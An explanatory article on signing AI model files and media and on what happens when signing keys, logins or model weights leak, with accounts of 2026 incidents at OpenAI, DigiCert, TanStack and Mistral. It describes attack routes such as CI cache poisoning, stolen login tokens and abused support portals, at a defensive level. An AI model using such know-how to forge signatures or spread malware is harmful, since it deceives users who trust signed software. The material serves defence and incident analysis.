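# Trust in signed AI models and media after signing keys or model weights leak

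## What a signature proves and what can leak

A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had the secret key. Software companies have signed their programs for decades, and web browsers rely on signatures to open secure pages. AI has added two uses. Developers sign model files so that downloaders can tell the genuine release from an altered copy. Makers of cameras, photo editors and image generators attach signed records to pictures so that viewers can find out where the pictures came from.

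All of this depends on keeping certain secrets, and they sometimes leak. The harm depends on which secret leaked. Because the cases are easy to confuse, it helps to follow one signature from beginning to end first.

### Signing a model file

Suppose a small laboratory wants to publish a language model. Nearly all of the model is weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces, and for simplicity they sit in a single file. The laboratory first runs this file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash, or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line note or a hundred gigabytes of weights. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard for signatures, requires a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that hashes to a value picked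 in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. The digest therefore identifies the file for practical purposes, and the laboratory can sign the digest instead of the file.

Next the laboratory needs a pair of keys. RSA is one of the three signature methods that NIST approves, and with unrealistically small numbers a reader can follow it on a calculator. The laboratory multiplies two prime numbers, 13 and 19, to get 247. It publishes 247 and a small exponent, 5, as its public key. From the primes it also works out another exponent, 29, which reverses the effect of the 5. (5 × 29 is 145, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 36, the smallest number that both 13 − 1 and 19 − 1 divide.) The 29 is the signing key, which the laboratory keeps secret.

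Say the digest of the model file is 42. To sign it, the laboratory raises 42 to the power of 29 and keeps the remainder after division by 247:

42²⁹ mod 247 = 35

It publishes 35 next to the model as its signature. A downloader hashes the file that arrived, gets 42, and raises the signature to the public exponent:

35⁵ mod 247 = 42

The two values agree, so the check passes. If somebody alters a few weights on the way, the file hashes to something else, say 43, while the signature still gives 42, and the check fails. To forge a matching signature, the attacker would need a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 247. With numbers this small, anyone can find one by trying every candidate. NIST therefore requires the number used in place of 247 to have at least 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 decimal digits. Real implementations also pad the digest before raising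 it to a power.

Now suppose the attacker has copied the private key, 29, from the laboratory's server. The attacker signs the doctored file by computing 43²⁹ mod 247 = 101. Anyone checking the signature computes 101⁵ mod 247 = 43, so the doctored file passes the same check as the genuine one, and no one can tell from 101 who computed it.

A model release usually has many files, so the signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lists every file with its hash and covers the whole list with one signature. If someone replaces a file, it no longer matches its listed hash. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues presented the tool for this format in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). It works for models of any format and size, and the signer can use an ordinary key, a company's own certificates or the keyless method described below.

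### Certificates, revocation, time-stamps and logs

Checking a signature shows which key signed a file, but not who owns the key. NIST gives the example that anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. To link a key to its owner, software relies on a certificate, a short signed document stating that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. A certificate authority (CA) issues it, normally after some check on the applicant. The downloader's software comes with the public keys of a limited number of trusted CAs. One CA may also certify another, so the software often has to follow a chain of certificates until it reaches a key it already holds. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the certificate format and the rules for following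 these chains.

If a key leaks before its certificate expires, the CA revokes the certificate by publishing a notice that tells everyone to stop relying on it. The traditional notice is a signed list of serial numbers. The CA reissues the list every hour, day or week, and checking software should consult the latest one. Cooper points out that users may not reliably learn of a revocation until the next list is due. Software can instead ask a server about a single certificate. This is quicker, but the software then has to trust the server's answer, whereas a signed list can travel over any untrusted channel. Either delay adds to the time the owner needs to notice the theft. The time from the theft until checking software stops accepting the key is the exposure window.

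Revocation creates a problem for older signatures. The laboratory may have signed ten good models before the thief arrived, and people who downloaded them would like to go on trusting them. A trusted time-stamp makes that possible. Soon after signing, the laboratory sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The authority sees only the hash and learns nothing about the model. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, written for developers who work with signed media, likens the arrangement to a notary service. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, give the procedure for checking an old signature:

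1. Check that the time-stamp is itself genuine and belongs to this signature.
2. Read the time from it and confirm that it falls within the certificate's period of validity.
3. Look up whether the CA has revoked the certificate, and if so, confirm that the revocation date is later than the time-stamp.

If all of this holds, the signature remains valid even though the certificate no longer is. But a time-stamp shows only that a signature existed by a certain time, not who made it. A forgery that the thief had stamped during the exposure window therefore also passes, unless the CA moves the revocation date back to the time of the theft, as Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* asks. For the same reason, Adams and colleagues allow for rules that give signers a fixed period to report a compromised key, and a signature may not count as definitely valid until that period ends. If the time-stamping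 authority's own key is stolen, the thief can produce backdated stamps, so the authority's stamps can't be trusted on their own. Only an audit trail or a second stamp from another authority can then distinguish genuine stamps from forged ones.

The remaining tool is the transparency log, a public record to which the operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove them undetected. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a log for website certificates, so that domain owners can spot certificates they never requested. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single top hash remains. Any change to an old entry changes the top hash. To prove that it contains an entry, the log supplies only the neighbouring hashes that a checker needs to recompute the top hash. That takes at most three hashes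 in a log of seven entries and about thirty in a log of a billion.

If an intruder takes over a signer's identity and signs with it, the log records the signature like any other. Most of the log's benefit therefore depends on someone watching it for unexpected entries. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security firm's work on a monitoring tool that alerts software maintainers when an unexpected signature appears under their identity. Laurie and colleagues note that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so they still count each log among the parties that users have to trust.

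Sigstore, an open-source signing project, combines these pieces. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a process for models in which the laboratory's training system proves its identity with a login token, receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model, and signs. The signature and certificate go into a log that records the time, so a downloader can verify the model long after the certificate has expired. This is usually called keyless signing, although a key does exist for a few minutes. The laboratory has no long-lived key to guard, so a thief would target the login instead.

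### What "valid" leaves open

When a signature check succeeds, the downloader knows that someone used this key to sign exactly these bytes, and that a certificate authority had tied the key to the named owner. A hacked download server or a dishonest mirror site therefore cannot substitute a different file unnoticed.

Concluding that the key's owner made a signature requires a further inference. NIST treats a valid signature as evidence that can be shown to a third party and that the signer cannot easily disown later, but this depends on the private key staying secret. Once the key has leaked, signatures still verify, but they no longer show that the owner made them. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a keyless signature shows only that somebody logged in successfully with a certain identity at a certain time. It does not show that the person had any right to the account or should have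 signed that particular file.

A signature does not make content true. C2PA (2025), the coalition behind the Content Credentials standard for signed records of a picture's origin and editing, does not claim that the recorded history is "true". A credential that passes validation shows that the record is intact and that the signer is on a known trust list. C2PA's security guidance lists a simple possible attack in which someone photographs a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what it captured, and viewers may take the result for a picture of a real event.

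A signature doesn't prove that a model is safe either. If an insider plants a backdoor before release, or the training data are poisoned, the laboratory's signature on the flawed file is still valid. Downloaders need other evidence of safety, such as tests of the model's behaviour. If a signature check fails, the file may be malicious, or the download may have been cut off. NIST states that a failed check permits no conclusion about whether the data are correct.

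### Four different leaks

Someone who has copied the laboratory's signing key can sign any file, including new false statements, on any computer at any time, and every check will attribute the file to the laboratory. However, as C2PA notes for media, a stolen key does not let an attacker impersonate other signers.

A certificate authority (CA) can revoke a signing key's certificate, but the revocation takes time to reach verifiers. If several users or products share the key, revocation may also invalidate their honest signatures. If the certificate has no revocation mechanism, C2PA's fallback is to remove the issuing CA from the trust list, which invalidates every credential that depends on that CA.

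An intruder who controls the developer's login, build server or signing service can have the genuine key sign anything they submit, without ever seeing the key. Similarly, someone who can feed a false image into a camera's signing process can get the camera to sign it. In both cases, the ability to obtain signatures lasts as long as the access does.

Here the owner has to cut off the intruder's access, since the intruder could use a new key in the same way. The signatures the intruder has already obtained remain. With keyless signing, revoking the certificate achieves little, because it expires within minutes and the log shows that the signature was made before then. Sigstore leaves it to the identity provider to deal with compromised accounts. The owner has to identify the bad files one by one and persuade those who check signatures to reject them, for instance through a blocklist.

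Anyone with the model weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it, and skip any step in which the developer's own service would have signed or labelled the output. Stealing the weights doesn't break any signature. If the developer signed the weight file, the signature still verifies on a stolen copy, because identical bytes have an identical hash. Whoever receives the copy can therefore confirm that it is genuine.

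Developers cannot revoke leaked weights. They can revoke the file's signing certificate, but leaked copies will work just as well afterwards. Court orders and takedown requests may slow the spread of copies, but they don't affect copies kept offline.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator places in its output, and the watermark key determines the pattern. If the same secret key is used to add and detect the pattern, anyone who has it can watermark things the generator never made, such as a genuine photograph, which then appears to be AI-generated. They can also edit watermarked content and test it privately until the watermark is no longer detected.

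The developer can switch to a new key for future output. But output with the old mark is already in circulation, so the developer has to choose between a detector that still accepts the old pattern, including forgeries, and one that no longer recognises older genuine output.

A single break-in can involve more than one of these. The same server may hold the weights and the signing key, and the owner may be unable to tell from the records whether an intruder copied the key or only used it for an afternoon. These possibilities call for different repairs, so after any leak the owner needs to establish early what was taken and whether it can be revoked.

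## Exposed code-signing certificates at OpenAI and DigiCert in 2026

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI twice had to decide what to do about signing keys that an intruder might have copied. The keys sign the programs through which people use its models, such as the ChatGPT app for Mac, but not the models themselves. A thief could have used them to pass off malware as an OpenAI product. During the same weeks criminals used deception to get into DigiCert, a large certificate authority, where they obtained certificates in other companies' names and used them to sign malware. OpenAI announced its revocations about a month ahead, while DigiCert revoked each certificate within a day of identifying it and backdated the revocation to the day of issue. The number of genuine files each revocation would invalidate explains much of the difference.

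### OpenAI's two exposures

Software companies usually sign apps with an automated workflow that downloads the outside libraries it needs, receives the signing certificate and its key, and produces a signed program. Malicious code in one of those libraries then runs in the same place as the key. On 31 March 2026, the workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used developer library, which attackers had published as version 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas, and to the material for notarisation, Apple's separate malware check.

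The cause was a configuration mistake. The workflow identified an outside component by a floating tag, which can point to different versions over time, instead of by the hash of an exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a release before anyone had time to examine it.

OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and concluded that the malware had "likely not successfully exfiltrated" the certificate. It based this conclusion on when the malicious code ran, when the workflow placed the certificate in the job, and the order of the steps, since code that runs before the certificate arrives has nothing to steal. OpenAI did not provide the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check this reasoning. It also found no malware signed in its name, but still treated the certificate as compromised.

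Six weeks later, a second attack exposed OpenAI's signing certificates. On 11 May, according to 9to5Mac's *PSA* (2026), attackers compromised TanStack, another open-source library, in a wave of attacks known as Mini Shai-Hulud. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and, through them, some of the company's internal code repositories, which held signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) lists the Android signing key as affected too.

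The evidence in May was less reassuring than in March. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had taken "limited credential material" from the repositories, but did not specify whether this included any signing keys. It again reported that it had seen no misuse. OpenAI had begun introducing stricter settings for package downloads after the Axios incident, but the two computers had not yet received them. Judging by the version numbers, the Mac certificate OpenAI now had to withdraw was the replacement it had introduced after Axios.

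OpenAI set two deadlines for Mac users. It revoked the first certificate on 8 May, 38 days after the malicious Axios code ran, and scheduled the second revocation for 12 June, 32 days after the TanStack compromise.

### Notarisation as a second gate

A downloaded Mac program normally needs more than a valid signature, which reduces the risk of leaving a possibly stolen certificate in force for a month. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, a developer who distributes an app outside the App Store signs it with a Developer ID certificate, which Apple issues. The developer, or anyone else in the distribution chain, then sends a copy to Apple for notarisation. Apple scans it for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a ticket, which it stores on its servers and which the developer may also attach to the app. Under its default settings, Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that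 checks downloaded software, requires both the signature and the ticket.

A thief with OpenAI's old key could sign a fake ChatGPT app, and the signature would verify. But the fake would lack a notarisation ticket, which the thief could get only by submitting the file to Apple. OpenAI stopped new notarisations under the old certificate and worked with Apple to keep them blocked, so macOS would refuse the fake by default. Genuine copies of ChatGPT already had tickets and kept working, so new notarisations could be blocked immediately and the certificate revoked later.

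The block was needed because notarisation means only that Apple's scan found no known malware, so a thief's newly written malware might pass.

The owner of a stolen key normally has no list of what the thief has signed. But every notarised app has to go through Apple, so OpenAI could review all notarisations under its certificate and confirm that it had expected each one. This addressed the remaining risk of a forgery notarised between 31 March and the block, which would have kept its ticket.

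Users can still override Gatekeeper and open an app without a notarization ticket, and a convincing fake installer might include instructions for doing so. Delaying revocation for a month left that risk open. OpenAI promised to revoke sooner if it saw misuse, but that could help only after someone had noticed a fake.

OpenAI delayed revocation because it also affects genuine apps. According to Apple's *Developer ID certificates*, an app signed with a revoked certificate can no longer be installed, and copies already installed will no longer launch. OpenAI described a milder effect, in which macOS blocks new downloads and first launches, and warned that older versions might stop working. A user whose app no longer opens can't use its built-in updater to get a newly signed version, so the month's delay gave the updater time to reach most people.

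After the May revocation, macOS reported old but genuine copies of OpenAI's ChatGPT app as malware and moved some to the Trash, as heise's *Alleged malware* describes. Moonlock's *macOS is flagging the ChatGPT app as malware. Here's why* covers the same warnings.

### Choosing the revocation date

A revocation notice carries an effective date, which may lie well before the day on which the CA publishes the notice.

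The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for certificates that several platforms trust. Its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) apply the usual time-stamp test to the revocation's effective date, so only signatures time-stamped before that date remain valid.

Suppose a CA issues a certificate on day 0, and a thief copies the key on day 10. The owner notices on day 40, and the CA publishes the revocation the same day. Between the theft and the revocation, the owner keeps signing genuine releases and the thief signs malware. All the files below have accurate time-stamps.

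| File | Time-stamp | Revocation dated day 40 | Dated day 10 | Dated day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine release A | day 5 | valid | valid | rejected |
| Forgery B | day 15 | valid | rejected | rejected |
| Genuine release C | day 25 | valid | rejected | rejected |
| Forgery D | day 35 | valid | rejected | rejected |
| Forgery E | day 50 | rejected | rejected | rejected |

If the notice sets the revocation date at day 40, all genuine releases keep their valid signatures, but so does any malware signed during the exposure window. The revocation only stops forgeries made after the discovery, such as E. Anyone who receives B or D next year will still see a valid signature.

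If the CA sets the revocation date to day 10, every forgery fails verification, and release A stays valid because its timestamp proves it existed before the theft. Release C is genuine but also fails, because it was signed after the theft with the same key as the forgeries B and D, and the signature alone cannot distinguish them. The owner has to sign C again with a new key and distribute the new copy to users.

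Setting the revocation date to day 0 invalidates everything ever signed with the certificate. The owner loses A as well as C, but nobody needs to know when the theft took place.

Real owners rarely know when the key was stolen. Suppose investigators find the first suspicious login on day 18 and choose that as the revocation date. Forgery B, stamped on day 15, stays valid. If they choose day 8, which is too early, the owner also loses the signatures on files released on days 8 and 9, but can sign those files again. A date that is too late leaves malware with a valid signature, and nobody may notice. The CA/Browser Forum therefore tells CAs that after a key compromise, the date should be the earliest one on which anybody suspects the theft could have occurred. The CA has to investigate for itself and use a past date if it finds that appropriate.

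This sorting works only for signatures with a trusted time-stamp. A program may record its own signing date, but that date comes from the signer's clock, which the thief can set to day 5. After revocation, the checking software can't distinguish an unstamped release A from an unstamped forgery that also gives day 5, so it must reject both or accept both. Rejecting them means that a revocation dated day 40 invalidates all the owner's earlier unstamped releases, while accepting them lets the thief keep producing "day 5" files for years. A distributor might be able to verify individual files with outside evidence, such as a dated backup that already contains the file's hash, but ordinary users have no such record.

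Mac apps do carry evidence of when they were signed, since Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* requires a secure time-stamp with the signature. But Apple's rule on revoked Developer ID certificates makes no exception for apps signed before a theft. As the rule is worded, a Mac revocation belongs in the day 0 column, whatever the certificate's owner knows about the intrusion. OpenAI could not keep its old releases working by choosing a cutoff date, so it postponed the revocation until most users had new ones.

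### DigiCert's backdated revocations

On 2 April 2026, someone posing as a customer contacted DigiCert's support team by chat and sent a ZIP file that looked like a screenshot. It contained a Windows screensaver file, which runs like any other program. Security software blocked four attempts to deliver the file, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert's staff found the infection the next day and considered the matter closed. They had not checked whether every analyst who received such files was running the detection software. One was not, and that second computer stayed infected until 14 April. DigiCert described the attack in an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker for certificate authorities, and *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) retells it day by day.

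From there the attackers entered the support portal, where analysts can view an account as the customer sees it. This view included initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but the customer had not yet collected. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* quotes the company as saying that a code combined with an approved order was enough to obtain the certificate.

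These were extended validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA checks the applicant's identity more strictly and the key must be kept in protective hardware. Neither safeguard stopped the attackers, who collected certificates that the CA had approved after checking the real customers. The hardware protects only existing keys, and the attackers used the codes to set up new ones. *When Certificate Trust Fails*, by Airlock Digital, which sells software for controlling which programs may run, points out that no customer lost an existing private key. The customers in whose names the attackers received certificates included the PC makers Lenovo, Shuttle and Palit, the technology company Tencent, and the German security firm DigiFors, according to heise's *After malware attack*.

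Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attackers. Outsiders had found 11 of the 27 on malware and reported them, and DigiCert's own investigators found the other 16. DigiCert revoked the remaining 33 as a precaution because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. SecurityWeek reports that the 11 certificates found by outsiders were used to sign malware, while heise reports that all 27 were. Airlock Digital searched VirusTotal, which scans submitted files with many antivirus programs, and found 39 samples signed with the revoked certificates. The malware belonged to the Zhong Stealer family, which is linked to cryptocurrency theft.

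Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* quotes the incident report as saying that DigiCert set each revocation date to the day of issue. This corresponds to the day 0 column. It did almost no harm for the 27 certificates that the thieves had held from the start, because the rightful customers had never collected them and so had signed no genuine releases with them. Any harm would come from revoking the 33 others, since some of those customers may have received their certificates normally and signed real software. NewMaxx advises companies in that position to sign their software again and warns that the effect on old files varies with the platform and the timestamp.

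DigiCert revoked each affected certificate within 24 hours of discovering it, but the discoveries came late. Third parties began reporting misused certificates on 5 April, and DigiCert handled the reports as routine abuse cases for more than a week while the attackers still had access to the second computer. According to a newsletter from SANS, a security training organisation, DigiCert found the second infection only through its later investigation. DigiCert credited an outside researcher with helping to uncover it. It completed the revocations by 17 April, fifteen days after the break-in.

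The CA/Browser Forum's rules require a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its key is compromised or reasonable assurance that it has signed malware. A CA may delay if a platform maker asks it to because immediate revocation could do widespread harm. Apple issues Developer ID certificates itself, and OpenAI's one-month grace period follows similar reasoning.

Around the start of May, Microsoft's Defender antivirus wrongly flagged two DigiCert root certificates, which sit at the top of the chain of trust, as malware and removed them from some Windows computers. Those computers could then no longer connect securely to websites that used DigiCert certificates, heise reported. Withdrawing trust from DigiCert itself would have a similar effect. Microsoft corrected the error, but its cause is unclear. SANS relays a Microsoft statement that connected the false alarm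 to the breach, while DigiCert (2026) calls the misissued certificates a separate event.

### Earlier delays and an expired key that still worked

DigiCert's fifteen days were quick by the standards of a decade earlier. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured how long CAs took to revoke certificates that criminals had used to sign Windows malware. Revocation lists give the effective date of each revocation but not the day the entry first appeared, so the researchers downloaded 215 lists every day from April to September 2017. They recorded 2,617 new entries and could match 254 of these certificates to signed malware on VirusTotal.

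CAs revoked the certificates between one and 1,553 days after the malware was first detected. The median delay was 38 days and the mean 171.4, because a minority of certificates stayed in force for years. CAs at the time had seven days to revoke a certificate after being alerted. The figures do not show whether a CA ignored a warning or never received one. They also exclude certificates that were never revoked and the time malware circulated before detection, so the true exposure was longer.

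To estimate how many abusive certificates nobody had spotted, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. Catch and mark some fish, let them go, catch another batch, and see how many carry a mark. If the first catch has *n*₁ fish, the second *n*₂, and *p* fish are in both, the estimated population is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *p*

If two catches of 100 and 50 fish from a lake have 20 fish in common, the lake holds about 250. The researchers used two collections of signed malware as the two catches. They estimated that at least 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates were being used to sign malware at any one time, on average 2.74 times as many as the two collections contained together. Security companies share samples, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound. Code-signing certificates had no central register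 comparable to the public logs for website certificates.

CAs also set wrong revocation dates. Kim and colleagues call a revocation *hard* if it is dated to the day the certificate was issued and *soft* if it is dated later. Of 5,410 revocations, 82.8% were soft. In 132 cases the CA set a date after the certificate had expired, which left every properly signed and timestamped file valid, whether the owner or a thief had signed it. The team compared 891 soft revocations with the signing dates of known files and found 45 dated after the first malware was signed, by as much as 1,019 days. This left 250 malware files with valid signatures even though the CA had revoked the certificates. The paper's summary gives higher totals of 62 certificates and 402 files. These are all forgeries of types B and D in the table above, which survive because the CA chose a revocation date too close to the discovery.

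Even a correctly dated revocation works only if it reaches the user's computer. When Windows could not obtain revocation information, it let the program run without a warning. Thirteen of the revocation lists were unreachable throughout the study, and 788 certificates contained no address for checking revocation.

Expiry should at least stop a thief from making new signatures with an old key, but in 2022 it failed to do so for Windows drivers, which operate hardware and run inside the core of the system. The criminal group Lapsus$ stole and leaked internal files from the chip maker Nvidia, including two code-signing certificates that had expired in 2014 and 2018. Malware signed with them appeared within days. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* quotes the security researcher Bill Demirkapi, who observed that Windows still accepted the certificates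 for signing drivers.

Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) quotes an exception in Microsoft's policy that let Windows load drivers if their certificate was issued before 29 July 2015 and led back to one of a set of older CAs. The exception did not require proof of when the driver was signed, so a thief could use the certificate that had expired in 2014 to sign a new driver in 2022. Certificates issued after the cut-off would have needed a time-stamp, according to IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

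### What has changed since

Microsoft ended that exception by default in 2026. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) announced that from the April update, current versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 would no longer trust drivers from the old programme unless they were on a list of reputable drivers. Waxman acknowledged that the programme had made driver companies guard their own signing keys, which had led to abuse and theft. Under the new programme, Microsoft scans the drivers and signs them with keys it holds.

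The change takes effect gradually. Each computer first runs in an evaluation mode for at least 100 hours of use and, on Windows 11, three restarts. If it loads an old driver that the new policy would block, the evaluation starts over and the old trust rules stay in force. This avoids disrupting companies that depend on unusual hardware, but such a machine can stay open to a driver signed with the leaked Nvidia key. As the rule is worded, a malicious driver loaded during the evaluation would also prolong it.

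The CA/Browser Forum has also tightened its requirements. Since June 2023, owners have had to keep their keys in a hardware module, which makes the keys much harder to copy from a server but does not stop an intruder who can use the module to sign. The 24-hour limit for stolen keys and signed malware has applied since April 2024. Since 1 March 2026, new code-signing certificates have been limited to 460 days; DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* gives the previous maximum as 39 months.

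A shorter certificate lifetime limits how long a thief can keep signing if nobody notices the theft. It does not invalidate forgeries that already have a time-stamp, which requires a revocation with an early enough date. Computers can also be slow to learn of a revocation, because a CA must reissue its revocation list for code-signing certificates only once every seven days, and a computer may rely on its copy for up to ten days.

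## Signed model files and the TanStack attack of May 2026

OpenAI and Nvidia had to guard signing keys that stayed valid for months or years, and anyone who copied one could keep using it. Keyless signing has no such key to copy, but on 11 May 2026 attackers controlled, for about six minutes, the signing identity of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. In that time they published 84 malicious package versions with valid signed provenance. The packages contained code, not model weights, but their signatures came through Sigstore, which developers also use to sign models.

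### From model files to a signed release

Take the small laboratory from earlier, and suppose its release now has four files: two with weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. If the laboratory signed each file separately, downloaders would have four signatures to fetch and check, and files from different releases could get mixed up. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends a single signature over a list of all the files. With the OpenSSF format and Sigstore, the laboratory proceeds as follows:

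1. The signing tool hashes every file. It can hash many files in parallel and split very large ones into parts.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest. It can also hash the whole list, which gives the release one short identifier.
3. The laboratory's training system logs in to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a short-lived certificate for a fresh key pair.
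4. The tool signs the manifest with the private key of that pair.
5. Sigstore enters the signature and the certificate in its public log.
6. The laboratory uploads the model with a small extra file, which holds the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry. The model files themselves stay as they were.

To verify the release, a downloader gives the tool the model folder, the signature file, the identity that should have signed and the login provider that should have confirmed that identity. The tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. Someone who needs only some of the files, for example because the release contains the same model in several formats, can check just those.

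The two names are essential, because anyone with an account at a login provider that Sigstore accepts can put a valid signature on a doctored model, though under the wrong name. IBM, which signs its Granite models this way, tells users to check for an IBM address and IBM's own login server. Downloaders should get these names from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the model there can probably replace the instructions too.

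Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format can also cover datasets. It also accepts self-signed certificates, for which no outside authority confirms the signer's name.

A signature does not show what an insider changed before signing, so CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on release. Google wants users to verify the model each time it changes hands: on upload to a model hub, on installation in an application, and before anyone trains it further. Google adds that the guarantee holds only if the training system has not been compromised. The TanStack attackers compromised the equivalent system for software, the build system.

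### Who signs and who checks

Every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries a signature in the OpenSSF format, according to a CoSAI paper co-edited by an NVIDIA employee. NVIDIA marks these models with a badge on their web pages, but users have to run a separate tool to verify them. IBM calls its own model signing experimental. To verify a model, its users must install the tool, make sure they have downloaded all the large files and changed nothing in the folder, and then run a command. Models from both companies run just as well if the user skips the check.

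When the signing tool came out in April 2025, Google and Sigstore proposed that training software automatically sign models when developers save them and that model hubs verify the signatures on upload. Until that happens, most of the protection depends on downloaders checking signatures themselves. According to a 2026 InfoWorld headline cited by the consultancy Ratna Security, a malicious model posing as an OpenAI release was downloaded 244,000 times. Such a file would have failed a check against OpenAI's identity, but only downloaders who expected a signature would have had reason to run one.

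Even careful downloaders often run a file that the developer never signed. Large models need more memory than most personal computers have, so people use quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen. Someone other than the developer usually makes these copies. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized copies in the GGUF format on Hugging Face, a large public host of AI models. Two had no weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and be sure of getting an identical file. All 198 lacked a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, because GGUF has no field for it.

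Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files in the most common variant. They added the missing compiler setting for decimal arithmetic and, for some models, the recipe for compressing different parts of the model. With these details, seven of eight files came out identical on ordinary PC processors, so better records would make many more of these files reproducible.

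CoSAI recommends a new signature after every conversion, and the person who makes the copy could sign it. Liu and Tsai object that this signature shows only who made the copy. A dishonest converter can validly sign a doctored copy, and nothing in the signature ties the copy to the weights the developer released.

### Six minutes inside TanStack's release process

TanStack publishes its libraries on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Its keyless release workflow on GitHub, a code-hosting service, obtained a short-lived login token and presented it to npm. The workflow also used the token to get a certificate from Sigstore and sign a provenance attestation, a statement of which repository and workflow built the package.

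The attackers published malicious TanStack packages without needing a stored key or password. They proposed a change to TanStack's public code, and a misconfigured workflow ran it. Their code left tainted files in a cache that the genuine release workflow later used. When that workflow ran, the attackers' code took the login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists two malicious versions of each of 42 packages, published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes TanStack as saying that "no npm tokens were stolen". The malicious packages' attestations gave the correct repository, workflow and branch, so nobody could tell them from those on genuine releases.

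The malicious code searched each victim's computer for passwords and access keys. It also looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same code inside. The worm spread to more than 170 packages and exposed the certificates that OpenAI then had to replace.

The attack also reached the French AI developer Mistral, whose software kit lets programmers call its models from their own applications. Mistral (2026) traced the compromise to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. Its three compromised npm packages were harmless because the malicious code depended on a file that did not exist. The malicious code in version 2.4.6 of the Python kit did work, and on Linux it began collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded the kit. The npm versions were published at 22:45 UTC, about three hours after the TanStack packages, according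 to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026).

GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that the Python package bypassed Mistral's normal release process and that Mistral's repository contained no matching commit or release run. A downloader who required evidence of the normal process could have rejected this package, but the same check would have accepted the TanStack packages.

Keyless signing limited the damage. The attackers could no longer sign as TanStack once the release workflow had ended and its token had expired, whereas OpenAI's exposed certificates stayed valid for a month or more. But in six minutes the attackers got enough signed packages to start a worm, which then spread using credentials it found on victims' computers. TanStack had no signing key to protect, so its security depended on the workflow that logged in on its behalf, which proved easy to misconfigure.

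### Build levels and isolation

Some reports described the malicious packages as meeting Build Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that grades how well a build system protects its provenance records. The SLSA project replied that the packages' provenance records were cryptographically valid but that the build system that produced them did not meet Level 3.

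At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. This stops an outsider from passing off a package as the product of somebody else's repository, and npm's built-in provenance offers this protection. Level 3 adds three rules to isolate builds from each other, all of which the TanStack attack broke: one build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another uses, reach the platform's signing secrets, or affect the environment of a later build.

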